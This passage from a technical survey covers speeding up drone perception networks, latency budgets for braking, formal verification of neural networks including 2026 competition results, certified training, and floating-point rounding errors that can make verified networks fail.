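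The numbers passing between layers need ranges too, and engineers usually set these by running sample images through the network. If an unusual image later produces a value outside the range, the software replaces it with the nearest limit. The error from quantization can therefore be small on ordinary images and larger on unusual ones. Quantization also changes the network, so a proof about the version the engineers trained may not hold for the one on the vehicle.

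Pruning removes weights that contribute little. Deleting scattered weights saves storage but often little time, since most chips process weights in blocks. Removing whole filters saves both storage and time. If engineers remove half the filters in every layer, most layers need a quarter of the MACs, because they have half as many inputs and half as many outputs.

Distillation trains a small network to reproduce the outputs of a large one. In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Slow*, Crupi, Lamberti and colleagues (2026) used a network of 335 million weights to label indoor images with distances, then trained a network of under 700,000 weights on these labels. The small network's average distance error was 0.27 m, compared with 0.32 m when they trained it on noisy, incomplete measurements from a depth camera.

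Smaller input images reduce the computation in every layer that processes pixels. Halving the width and height cuts a convolutional layer's MACs to a quarter, and the saving is larger in attention layers, which compare every patch of the image with every other. In *Real-Time Branch-to-Tool Distance Estimation for Autonomous UAV Pruning*, Lin, Xue and colleagues (2026) halved the resolution in one of their networks, which reduced the number of patches from about 972 to 234 and the attention computation about 17-fold. Smaller images also lose detail. A 1 cm branch at 2 m is about five pixels wide in their camera's images, but only two or three at half the resolution.

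### PULP-Dronet on the GAP8

PULP-Dronet is a version of the steering network DroNet for the GAP8 chip, with about 320,000 weights and 41 million MACs per image. Niculescu, Lamberti and colleagues reduced the precision of its numbers from 16 bits to 8 in *Improving Autonomous Nano-drones Performance* (2021). This halved the storage for the weights from 0.64 to 0.32 MB and made the network 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast, at up to 19 frames/s. The chip's cores can multiply twice as many 8-bit numbers as 16-bit numbers at once, but other work, such as moving data, did not speed up as much.

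Rounding to 8 bits barely changed accuracy. Two software toolchains produced slightly different 8-bit networks. On images from the drone's own camera, these correctly judged whether a collision was likely in 88.6% and 90.0% of cases, compared with 88.1% and 90.5% for the same networks in 32-bit format. The 16-bit predecessor scored 89.1%. But on images recorded from a bicycle, the new networks scored 92.5% and 89.2%, well below the predecessor's 97.7%. Their 32-bit versions did no better on those images, so the loss came from changes in the networks' structure and training rather than from rounding.

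Niculescu and colleagues report an energy use of 3 to 4 mJ per frame, but this applies to a slower setting of the chip, at about 10 frames/s and 35 mW. At 19 frames/s the chip draws 102 mW, or about 5.4 mJ per frame. The difference hardly affects the drone's total power use, because its motors draw 7.3 W.

In flight, the drone processed at most 12.8 frames/s, about a quarter less than the 17 frames/s the same version reached on the bench. In *NanoCockpit*, Cereda, Giusti and Palossi (2026) found losses of 16% to 92% in seven such systems, including this one. In the worst case, a network that could process 63 images per second updated the drone's commands only five times a second. They trace many of these losses to software that takes an image, processes it and sends the result one step at a time, although the hardware could do all three at once. With software that overlaps these tasks, four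 other networks ran as fast in the complete system as they did alone.

The accuracy figures are a poor guide to how the drone flies in unfamiliar places. In a cardboard tunnel with a panel in the way, it crashed in all six attempts. It had learned to detect obstacles and to follow lanes from separate sets of images, and no image showed how to steer around an obstacle. On a public street, it flew for at least a minute without crashing in all 18 attempts, including 12 with a person in its path.

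### How much delay a drone can afford

Latency is a safety quantity because the vehicle keeps moving while the computer works. A drone flying at speed *v* covers *vt* during a delay *t*, then needs *v*²/(2*a*) to stop at a deceleration *a*. If an obstacle appears at a distance *d*, the drone stops in time only if

*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) ≤ *d*

For an obstacle 1.5 m ahead and a deceleration of 2 m/s², the allowed delay shrinks quickly as speed rises.

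| Speed | Braking distance | Distance left for the delay | Allowed delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.41 m/s | 0.50 m | 1.00 m | 0.71 s |
| 2.2 m/s | 1.21 m | 0.29 m | 0.13 s |
| 2.4 m/s | 1.44 m | 0.06 m | 0.025 s |

Increasing the drone's speed by 9%, from 2.2 to 2.4 m/s, cuts the time available for the computer to respond by more than 80%. Above 2.45 m/s, the drone hits the obstacle even if the computer responds instantly.

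Niculescu and colleagues tested this situation with PULP-Dronet. They made a cardboard sheet appear 1.5 m in front of the drone and disabled steering, so that it could only brake. At 1.41 m/s and 8.7 frames/s, the drone travelled 1.08 m and stopped 0.42 m short of the sheet. If it decelerated at 2 m/s², it covered 0.50 m while braking and the other 0.58 m during a delay of about 0.41 s before braking. Elsewhere, the paper gives the remaining gap as about 0.25 m, which would imply a delay of 0.53 s. Both delays are below the allowed 0.71 s, though the drone's real deceleration may have been different.

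Either delay is several times longer than the 0.115 s between frames, partly because an obstacle can appear just after the camera has taken an image. Capturing and processing the next image can then take two frame intervals, or 0.23 s. Smoothing adds further delay. To reduce noise in the computed speed, the team set each new speed command to 60% of the newly computed speed plus 40% of the previous command. When the computed speed drops to zero, the command is still at 40% of its old value after one frame and 16% after two. The network's collision probability for an obstacle also sometimes swung between more than 0.8 and less than 0.3, so the team added a term that builds up over successive frames while the probability is above 0.3 and slows the drone further. An unreliable network can therefore delay the drone's response as well as reduce accuracy, because the software needs several outputs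 before it responds fully.

With the chip at its faster setting, 12.8 frames/s, the drone could brake in time from 1.65 m/s. In a 110 m corridor, it completed all five flights at an average speed of 1.72 m/s, four of five at 1.96 m/s and one of five at 2.29 m/s. The training data included some images of this corridor. Besides latency, the drone's tilt was a problem at high speed, because it leaned forward to accelerate and its camera then pointed mostly at the floor.

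### Choosing between a fast network and an accurate one

An accurate estimate is no use if it arrives too late to act on. Suppose one network takes 0.05 s and misjudges distances by up to 0.2 m, while another takes 0.4 s and is never more than 0.05 m off. To stop safely, the drone needs enough room for the distance it travels while the network runs, its braking distance and the possible error. At 1.8 m/s, with the same deceleration as before, that is 0.09 + 0.81 + 0.20 = 1.10 m with the fast network and 0.72 + 0.81 + 0.05 = 1.58 m with the accurate one. If an obstacle appears 1.5 m ahead, the drone with the more accurate network may hit it. Below about 0.43 m/s, the accurate network is safer, because its extra delay adds less distance than the fast network's extra error.

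Lin and colleagues compared five networks that estimate distance from the left and right images of a stereo camera, for use on a drone that prunes trees. They trained and tested the networks on computer-generated images of 115 trees, then timed them on a Jetson Orin module. Two are versions of an existing network, DEFOM-Stereo, with a small and a large image encoder (ViT-S and ViT-L). In the other three, they cut the part that turns image features into depth from about 66 layers to 14, 6 and 3, and made other reductions.

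| Network | Time per image | Frames per second | Mean distance error | Mean relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 1,180 ms | 0.8 | 27 cm | 5% |
| ViT-S | 450 ms | 2.2 | 23 cm | 4% |
| PrunePlus | 300 ms | 3.3 | 64 cm | 15% |
| PruneStereo | 145 ms | 6.9 | 58 cm | 21% |
| PruneNano | 118 ms | 8.5 | 112 cm | 38% |

The largest network, ViT-L, was 2.6 times slower than ViT-S and no better at measuring distance. It matched the two images slightly more precisely, with an average error of 1.63 pixels against 1.74. But with this camera, an error of one pixel changes the computed distance by about 7 cm for a branch 2 m away and by about 2 m for an object 10 m away. A few poor matches in the background can therefore outweigh better matches elsewhere.

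Lin and colleagues reject the two fastest networks. They argue that frequent but wrong distance estimates are more dangerous than slower, more consistent ones, because the controller may act on a wrong estimate and operate the cutter at an unsafe distance. They recommend PrunePlus over ViT-S because it updates faster. At its approach speed of 0.3 m/s, the drone flies 9 cm per update with PrunePlus and 13.5 cm with ViT-S.

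ViT-S does better at this speed on Lin and colleagues' figures. If the average relative errors apply to a branch 2 m away, ViT-S is about 8 cm off and PrunePlus about 29 cm. Adding the distance flown per update gives 22 cm for ViT-S and 38 cm for PrunePlus, and PrunePlus has the smaller total only above about 1.4 m/s. Lin and colleagues suggest averaging several of PrunePlus's estimates to reduce its error. Averaging would reduce random errors, but it would not help if the network consistently misjudges thin branches. They have not yet tested any of the networks in a closed loop, and they could judge the results on real photographs only by eye.

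### Networks that take longer on difficult scenes

Some networks avoid a fixed trade-off by computing more only for scenes that seem to need it. Crupi and colleagues' small network for estimating distance runs on a GAP9 in up to three steps. The first uses a 40 × 40 pixel image and an ultrasound reading, the second adds a 160 × 160 pixel image, and the third adds an infrared sensor that measures 64 distances directly. After each step, a tiny extra network estimates how reliable the result is, and the process stops if the estimate exceeds a threshold. With 8-bit weights, everything fits in the chip's own memory.

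On recordings of indoor scenes, the adaptive version took 20.7 ms and 2.44 mJ per image on average, with a mean error of 0.27 m. Always running all three steps took 154.8 ms and 25.5 mJ and reduced the error to 0.22 m. Much of this accuracy comes from the infrared sensor, whose readings gave an error of 0.25 m without any network. The team simulated these readings from the true distances, so they were idealised. In about 1,000 frames recorded with the real sensors, the error was 0.74 m for the adaptive version and 0.63 m with all three steps.

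Safety depends on the longest time a network can take, rather than the average. In the stopping example, the longest allowable delay at 2.2 m/s is 0.13 s. The network's average time of 20.7 ms is well within that limit, but running all three steps takes 154.8 ms, which exceeds it. The network runs all three mainly on cluttered scenes, where collisions are more likely. LightGlue's early stopping has the same drawback. Even a network that always does the same amount of work can vary in speed, because it shares the computer with other programs and the chip may slow down as it warms up. Guaranteeing an upper limit on the time is a separate problem.

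### More updates, and later ones

Running several copies of a network at once produces more frequent updates but can delay each one. Wickramasuriya, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware- and Vision-in-the-Loop Validation of Deep Monocular Pose Estimation*, measured this with a network that estimates a drone's position relative to a ship. The network ran on a Jetson Orin NX alongside the flight controller, with each copy processing a different image. The last column of the table adds the time between updates to the average delay, because the drone must rely on each estimate until the next one arrives.

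| Copies | Updates per second | Average delay | Age of an estimate when the next arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 | 0.21 s | 0.42 s |
| 2 | 8.7 | 0.23 s | 0.34 s |
| 3 | 9.0 | 0.33 s | 0.44 s |
| 4 | 10.0 | 0.40 s | 0.50 s |

A second copy nearly doubles the update rate and adds only 0.02 s of delay. Beyond two, the copies mostly compete for the same processor. With four copies, the drone gets twice as many updates as with one, but it relies on older information.

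A Kalman filter can correct for much of this delay if it receives the time at which the camera took each image. Suppose a drone flies at 1.4 m/s, and the camera takes an image when the drone is at 10 m but the filter's estimate is 10.5 m. The network outputs a position of 10 m 0.4 s later, when the drone is at 10.56 m and the filter's estimate is 11.06 m. If the filter treats this output as current and corrects 90% of the difference, its new estimate is 10.11 m, which is 0.45 m too far back. A delayed Kalman filter instead returns to its stored estimate for the moment of the image, corrects it from 10.5 m to 10.05 m, and adds the 0.56 m of motion measured since then. Its new estimate is 10.61 m, which is 0.05 m too far ahead.

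Wickramasuriya and colleagues flew a drone this way in an indoor hall. A motion-capture system tracked the drone, a workstation generated the view of a ship the drone would have had at sea, and the on-board computer processed these images. With five updates per second and a total delay of about 0.55 s, the filter's position estimate was off by 6.6 cm on average, and the drone took off, flew 7.5 m out and back, and landed. The method depends on correct timestamps, which Ingenuity lost on its sixth flight. It also corrects only for the drone's own movement, which the inertial sensors measure. If a ship's deck rises or a person steps into the drone's path during the delay, the filter cannot account for it until the next estimate arrives.

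A delay matters more when the surroundings change quickly. Cereda and colleagues had one small drone follow another, using the same network at different update rates. When the leading drone averaged 0.34 m/s, the follower lost it in two of three runs at 10 updates per second, in one of three at 20, and in none at 39.

The researchers also had a drone follow a walking person, and a larger network did better despite its higher latency. With a small on-board network, which ran at 48 updates per second with a latency of 30 ms, the drone was on average 0.80 m from its intended position. A network with seven times as many weights, running on a remote computer at 40 updates per second with a latency of 169 ms, reduced this error to 0.65 m. When the researchers delayed the larger network's outputs by another half second, the error rose to 0.81 m, about the same as with the small network.

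## What can be proved about the perception network by itself?

Formal verification is the attempt to prove that, for every input *x* in a set *X*, a network's output *f*(*x*) lies in a set *Y* of acceptable outputs. Together, *X* and *Y* form the specification. For a network that finds runway corners, *X* could contain every image that differs from one photograph by at most two grey levels per pixel, and *Y* could contain every output that places all four corners within two pixels of their true positions.

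A verifier is a program that tries to answer this question. It may prove the property, find a counterexample (an input in *X* whose output is outside *Y*), or stop without an answer, usually because it runs out of time. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. Soundness matters more for safety because an unsound verifier can approve a dangerous network, while an incomplete one may leave a good network unproved.

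### Bounding the output

Consider a network with one input *x* between −1 and 1 and the output

*y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)

One of the two terms is always zero, so *y* is the distance of *x* from zero, and its true range is 0 to 1. A verifier has to derive limits like these from the network's formulas, without trying every input.

The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which computes lower and upper bounds on each unit in turn. Each ReLU here lies between 0 and 1, so *y* lies between 0 and 2. This upper bound is twice the true maximum because interval arithmetic treats the two units as independent, although both depend on the same *x* and cannot both equal 1.

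Linear bound propagation keeps track of this dependence. If the input *z* of a ReLU lies between a negative number *l* and a positive number *u*, a straight line bounds the ReLU from above:

ReLU(*z*) ≤ *u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*)

With *l* = −1 and *u* = 1, this gives ReLU(*x*) ≤ (*x* + 1)/2 and ReLU(−*x*) ≤ (1 − *x*)/2. Adding the two cancels *x* and gives *y* ≤ 1, which is exact. For the lower limit, any line *az* with slope *a* between 0 and 1 stays on or below the ReLU. A slope of 0 for both units gives *y* ≥ 0, which is also exact. A slope of 1 for the first unit and 0 for the second gives *y* ≥ *x*, which only guarantees *y* ≥ −1.

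CROWN, a widely used method, applies such bounds to networks with many layers. It works back from the output to the input, replacing each ReLU with its upper or lower line, until a linear formula in the pixel values bounds the output. The worst case of this formula is easy to compute by setting each pixel to whichever end of its range is worse. A refinement called α-CROWN also optimizes the slopes of the lower lines to tighten the bounds.

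### Splitting into cases

Linear bounds are often too loose to settle a question. Suppose the small network also subtracts a third unit:

*y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 0.5)

The specification requires that *y* is never negative, and this property holds. But even with the best slopes, linear bounds only guarantee *y* ≥ −0.25, so they neither prove nor refute it.

Branch and bound divides the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. Here, one split at *x* = 0 is enough to prove that *y* is never negative. If *x* is between −1 and 0, the first and third units are zero and *y* = −*x*, which is at least zero. If *x* is between 0 and 1, the first unit equals *x*, the second is zero, and the upper line for the third is now 0.5*x*. Therefore *y* ≥ 0.5*x*, which is also at least zero.

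An image has thousands of inputs, so dividing the range of each pixel is rarely practical. Verifiers for image networks usually split on the ReLU units instead. Each split creates two cases, one where the unit's input is negative and its output is zero, and one where its input is positive and passes through unchanged. Only undecided units, whose input could have either sign, need splitting. With *n* undecided units there can be up to 2ⁿ cases, which is about a million for 20 units and about 10³⁰ for 100. A verifier with tight bounds can settle many cases early, but its running time can still grow exponentially.

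Allowing larger pixel changes leaves more units undecided, so a proof that takes seconds for a change of one grey level may be infeasible for a change of ten. The number of undecided units also depends on how the network is built. A tool called Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more undecided units. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes a competition that included problems made with this tool. On a set of 120 original and rewritten problems, a basic verifier that used linear bounds and a search for counterexamples, without splitting, solved 52. The two best verifiers, which use branch and bound, solved all 120.

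### Which images should a proof cover?

When a network has few inputs and each has a clear meaning, engineers can specify the set *X* directly. The networks in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, have five inputs that describe the situation of two aircraft, so an engineer can state a rule for every case in which the other aircraft is beyond a certain distance and below a certain speed. The first attempts to prove such rules took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three verifiers solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds each.

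No known formula separates the pixel arrays that show a runway from those that don't, and even a 64 × 64 colour image consists of 12,288 numbers. Engineers therefore start from images they already have and verify the network for small, specified changes to each one. *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues, 2024) points out that this gives no real guarantee for unseen images.

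The most common specification lets every pixel change independently by up to a fixed amount. This is mathematically convenient but matches real changes poorly. Suppose a white runway marking with a grey level of 200 lies next to asphalt with a level of 60. If the camera's view shifts by one pixel, some pixels along the edge change by 140 levels. A proof for changes of up to two levels does not cover this shift, but it covers many patterns of faint noise that no camera would produce.

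Other specifications describe a physical change with one or two numbers. For brightness, *X* can contain every image between a slightly darker and a slightly brighter copy of the original. For blur, it can contain every mixture of a sharp and a blurred copy. For camera movement, engineers can use a three-dimensional model of the scene to compute how each pixel changes. Some researchers instead put an image-generating network in front of the perception network, so that the proof covers a range of vehicle positions.

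Many proofs establish only that, when the image is altered, the network's output stays close to its output for the original image. A network that always reports a runway 1,000 m ahead satisfies this specification whatever the true distance. A useful specification compares the output with the true answer, which engineers know for labelled images but not for new ones in flight.

### Joint limits on keypoints

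Keypoints, such as the corners of a runway, have true positions, so they suit this kind of specification. But setting a separate limit for each one can be needlessly strict. In the earlier runway example, placing the two near corners one pixel too far apart changed the computed distance by about 25 m. To keep the distance error within 25 m, separate limits would have to restrict each corner's sideways error to half a pixel. A joint limit can restrict the difference between the two errors to one pixel and still allow both corners to shift four pixels sideways together, which causes a lateral error of only 3 m.

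*From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) proves joint limits for a network that finds 23 keypoints on a parked airplane. The network has about 657,000 weights and takes a 64 × 64 image. For each keypoint it outputs a heatmap, a grid of scores whose highest value marks the estimated position. The verifier first computes a set that contains every heatmap the network could produce for the images in *X*. It then searches this set for heatmaps whose peaks break the joint limit, using a mixed-integer linear program (an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers). If it finds none, the joint limit is proved. If it finds any, the result is "unknown", because the set also contains heatmaps that the network can't produce.

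Luo and Liu tested the method on 200 photographs. In one experiment, they pasted a person, vehicle or other airport object beside the airplane, and *X* contained every mixture of the original and altered images. They allowed a pose error of 10° about each axis and 4, 4 and 20 m along the three axes, then tightened these limits in steps. The table compares their method with an earlier one that sets separate limits. For the testing column, they tried 100 random mixtures per photograph and counted the photographs for which all 100 passed.

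| Allowed pose error | Photographs acceptable before the change | Passed testing | Proved with joint limits | Proved with separate limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10°; 4, 4 and 20 m | 200 | 100% | 99.5% | 47.5% |
| 5°; 2, 2 and 10 m | 198 | 100% | 99.0% | 0% |
| 2°; 0.8, 0.8 and 4 m | 190 | 100% | 71.6% | 0% |
| 1°; 0.4, 0.4 and 2 m | 97 | 88.7% | 10.3% | 0% |

The percentages count only photographs on which the network met the limit before any change. At the strictest limit, fewer than half of the 200 photographs qualified, so the 10.3% is ten photographs. The true share that withstands the change is between 10.3% and 88.7%, because the method can fail to prove properties that hold and random testing can miss counterexamples. Luo and Liu attribute the gap to the method's loose bounds on the heatmaps.

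Objects that covered part of the airplane made proofs harder. At the loosest limit, the proved share was 95.4% with one such object and 51.6% with mixtures of four images, each containing a different object. The average time per photograph rose from 40 to 231 seconds on a server. For brightness changes of up to two grey levels, the proved share was 99.0% at the loosest limit and 7.2% at the strictest.

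These sets are much narrower than their descriptions suggest. Mixing a clean image with one that contains a person covers that person fading in at one fixed spot, but not the same person standing a metre to the left. A mixture of four altered images shows four faint objects, never two solid ones. Luo and Liu also use a linear approximation to convert the allowed pose errors into keypoint limits, so the proof covers the keypoints exactly but the airplane's pose only approximately.

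### The 2026 verification competition

VNN-COMP is an annual competition in which the organisers run verifiers on the same problems, using rented computers of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, no answer earns 0, and an incorrect answer loses 150. The organisers then scale the scores so that each of the 24 problem sets in the main track is worth at most 100 points. These are the top four in 2026.

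| Place | Verifier | Score, out of 2,400 | Problems solved, out of 3,373 | Penalised answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |

The high totals say little about cameras, since almost a third of the problems concern small sentence classifiers with only 30 inputs.

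Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, a verifier that was new in 2026, in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool from Anthropic. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) had ranked NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third a year earlier, and Vibecheck overtook both. Bak had already written another verifier, nnenum, and that experience probably helped.

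A verifier is a program and can contain bugs. The competition organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no equally simple check for a proof. They count a proof as correct unless another verifier finds a valid counterexample. In a set of 200 problems about vision transformers, which are image networks built from attention layers, a verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200, mostly in about one second each, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. The designers of this set had removed most problems with known counterexamples, so a false proof would probably go undetected. In another set, ACT received penalties on seven of the eight problems for which other verifiers found counterexamples. Its 200 proofs may be correct, but the competition does not establish that. Ladner and colleagues name proofs that a separate program can check as a long-term goal.

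### Results on perception tasks

The next table gives α,β-CROWN's results on five image tasks. "Refuted" means that the verifier found a counterexample.

| Task | Image size in pixels | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaRoom: recognise indoor objects as the camera moves | 32 × 56 | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| YOLO: detect an object | 52 × 52 | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Recognise traffic signs | 30 × 30 to 64 × 64 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
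| VGG-16: classify photographs | 224 × 224 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Collins Aerospace detector | about 640 × 640 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

MetaRoom comes closest to what a moving vehicle needs because its specification describes camera movement. However, the movements are only about 0.00001 m forwards or backwards, or a rotation of about 0.00025°. A drone flying at 1 m/s covers 0.00001 m in ten millionths of a second. Covering one metre of straight flight would take 50,000 such proofs, each spanning 0.00002 m. If the 56-pixel-wide image spans 56°, a rotation of 0.00025° shifts it by one four-thousandth of a pixel. Such a proof is almost no use in flight, since even sensor noise would normally change the image more.

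The six refuted MetaRoom problems aren't necessarily dangerous either. The specification gives each pixel the range of values it takes during the movement, but lets all pixels vary independently. A counterexample can therefore combine pixel values that never occur together in a real view.

For the YOLO task, the organisers used a simplified version of a popular object detector. The property holds if at least one of the network's predicted boxes still identifies the same object with sufficient confidence. Proving this would help show that an obstacle does not disappear from the output, but the property allows other boxes to report obstacles that don't exist.

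The traffic-sign networks store most or all of their weights as just +1 or −1, which suits them to small computers. They correctly classify between 82% and 96% of unaltered images of German signs. But in the 45 verification problems, which allow pixel changes of 1 to 15 grey levels, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36, 34 of them in less than six seconds each. These changes are deliberately chosen, so the result shows weakness against an attacker more than against ordinary camera noise.

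A large network is not always hard to verify. VGG-16 has 138 million weights, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, 15 in under 30 seconds each and the other three in about 18 minutes each. The properties allow changes to anything from a single pixel to the whole image, and the size of this region can matter more than the number of weights.

The Collins Aerospace detector has far fewer weights, 1.8 million, but its input has 1.2 million numbers. Four verifiers refuted all six properties. This shows that they can find counterexamples at a realistic image size, but not that they can prove a true property at that size. Ladner and colleagues do not describe what the six properties require, so it is unclear how much the properties matter in practice.

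### Training a network for proof

Engineers can also train a network to make proofs about it easier. Ordinary training reduces the error on each training image, and certified training also reduces an upper limit on the error over all permitted changes to that image. Engineers often compute this limit with interval arithmetic, which gives a loose limit but is fast enough to repeat millions of times. MTL-IBP, the method behind the results below, combines this limit with the error on deliberately altered images, because training on the loose limit alone reduces accuracy more.

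Ladner and colleagues report results for CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 photographs in ten categories. Ordinary accuracy is the share of 10,000 test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which the verifier also proves that no permitted pixel change alters the network's classification. The verifier had 1,000 seconds per image.

| Permitted change per pixel | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Ran out of time |
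|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 255 levels | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2 of 255 levels | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8 of 255 levels | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8 of 255 levels | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

The proofs come with a considerable loss of accuracy. Conventionally trained networks misclassify well under 10% of CIFAR-10 images, while the standard network in the first row misclassifies about one in six, even when the images are unchanged. For eight grey levels, a change a person would barely notice, it gets more than four in ten wrong. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on which errors threaten the vehicle. If the vehicle mostly encounters ordinary images, the lost accuracy may do more harm than the proofs prevent.

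The first two rows also show that a network can be robust even when the verifier cannot prove it. The wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the standard one, but the verifier ran out of time on more than twice as many of its images. If every unfinished property were true, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%. Choosing a network by its certified accuracy therefore partly favours networks that are easier to verify.

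More computing time helps only to a point. The competition included 60 problems from these networks and two similar ones, chosen to cover a wide range of difficulty. α,β-CROWN had already failed to solve 18 of them within the 1,000-second limit. The best verifier in the competition solved 38 of the 60.

### A navigation network trained on logical rules

In 2024, Bukhari and colleagues at Maynooth University tried to apply these ideas to a real robot. Their JetBot, a small wheeled vehicle with a Jetson Nano computer, followed a track made of Lego road plates. Its network had 234,136 weights and estimated the horizontal and vertical position of the track's centre from a 112 × 112 greyscale image. They trained it on only 385 images.

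They used differentiable logic, which turns a logical rule into a number that measures how badly the network breaks it. Each statement gets a truth value between 0 and 1. "A and B" becomes the smaller of the two values and "A or B" the larger. Training then minimises

*L* = *L*data + *λL*rule

where *L*data is the ordinary error, *L*rule is the violation of the rule, and *λ* sets the balance between them. The rule was that small pixel changes must not move the estimated track centre by more than a set amount. In each training step, the researchers searched for the pixel changes that broke the rule most and adjusted the weights to reduce the violation.

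Training with the rule made the network satisfy it far more often on the altered images the researchers tried, but did not lead to a useful proof. Two verifiers could not handle the network's structure, another stopped with an error, and a fourth returned "unknown". The researchers also found α,β-CROWN unsuitable, without modification, for a network that outputs positions instead of categories. Another tool, NNV, computed limits on the output. For pixel changes of 0.001, which is a quarter of one grey level if pixel values run from 0 to 1, NNV's limits allowed the horizontal position to be anywhere from 8 to 107 on the 112-pixel-wide image. Without the rule in training, the range was 9 to 107, so the rule had not made the network easier to verify. For pixel changes ten times as large, the limits covered the whole image with or without the rule.

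These limits don't establish that the network is sensitive to small changes, although Bukhari and colleagues interpret them as a sign that it is. NNV calculates a range that contains every possible output but may be much wider than the true range, so the network might still be stable. To show sensitivity, they would need a pair of nearly identical images with very different outputs.

Some of these obstacles have eased since 2024. Bukhari and colleagues name max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small patch, and the tanh function as difficult for verifiers. α,β-CROWN now supports both, and it proved all 18 properties on VGG-16, which contains max-pooling layers. Another obstacle is that training and verification use separate descriptions of the same property. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes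 the two as parallel pipelines. Verifiers share a formal specification language, VNN-LIB, while training methods start from an informal statement of the property. An engineer who translates the property slightly differently for each could train a network for one property and then try to prove another.

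## Does a proof about the network still hold on the device?

A verifier analyses a network as a set of formulas, but a drone runs a program that approximates them on a particular chip, so a proof about the formulas may not hold for the program. The program rounds its numbers, it may finish too late for its output to be useful, and a hardware fault may change a weight after verification.

### Rounding and the order of sums

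Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, lists α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and NNV among those that assume it for both the network and their own calculations. Computers usually run networks in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after each operation. The 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, so it can store 16,777,216 but not 16,777,217.

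Suppose a network adds up an obstacle score from four terms, and the drone brakes if the score is above 1:

16,777,216 + 1 + 1 − 16,777,216

Suppose a drone brakes if its network outputs 2 and flies on if it outputs 0, and the output is the sum 16,777,216 + 1 + 1 − 16,777,216. The exact answer is 2, so the drone should brake. A program that works from left to right in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic gets 0, because 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216 each time it adds a one. A program that adds the two ones first gets 2. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic would prove that the drone brakes, even though a drone running the first program would fly on.

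Few trained networks contain numbers this large. But small rounding errors occur in almost every sum, and they can change a decision when a score is very close to the threshold. They can also make a function lose a property it has in exact arithmetic. SoftSign, which some networks use in place of ReLU, computes *x*/(|*x*| + 1), which in exact arithmetic never decreases as *x* grows. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in 32-bit arithmetic where the output falls from 0.9375 to 0.93749994 as the input rises from 15 to about 15.000003.

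Engineers often don't control the order of additions. *TAO* (2025) attributes differences between runs of the same network to changes in that order, to software that merges several operations into one, and to how the processor schedules work. Some libraries always give the same result, but they are slower.

### Breaking networks that had passed

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that rounding can defeat a proof about an ordinary trained network. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier, on networks that classify small images. For each image, they reduced the brightness until the verifier could only just prove that no permitted pixel change would alter the classification. They then used the verifier to find the permitted image closest to being misclassified. Finally, they changed patches of this image at random, by at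 most 0.0000002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and ran the real network after each change.

The attack, tested on 64 images with five standard ways of computing a convolutional layer, produced a misclassified image in 82 of the 320 cases. The result depended heavily on the software. On the same graphics processor, the attack worked on 32 of the 64 images with Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, but on only 8 with ordinary matrix multiplication.

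A camera is unlikely to produce these images, because one grey level of an 8-bit camera is about 0.004, or 20,000 times the size of the final changes. Murray therefore searched among images that an 8-bit camera could record. The search targeted a certifier, a simple verifier that calculates how much the network's output can change for a given change of input. This certifier makes no rounding errors, but it assumes that the network makes none either. For three normally trained networks, at the usual limits on pixel changes, the search found no certified test image that rounding made unsafe.

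A small modification to the networks produced false certificates. Murray added a million to every output of the digit-recognition network's last hidden layer and subtracted the effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers near a million come in steps of 1/16, so finer detail is lost before the subtraction. The network still recognised 98.33% of handwritten digits, down from 98.40%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, Murray found a permitted variation that the network classified differently. Similar changes to networks for clothing and for photographs produced 204 and 370 false certificates, or 2.5% and 7.9% of those issued.

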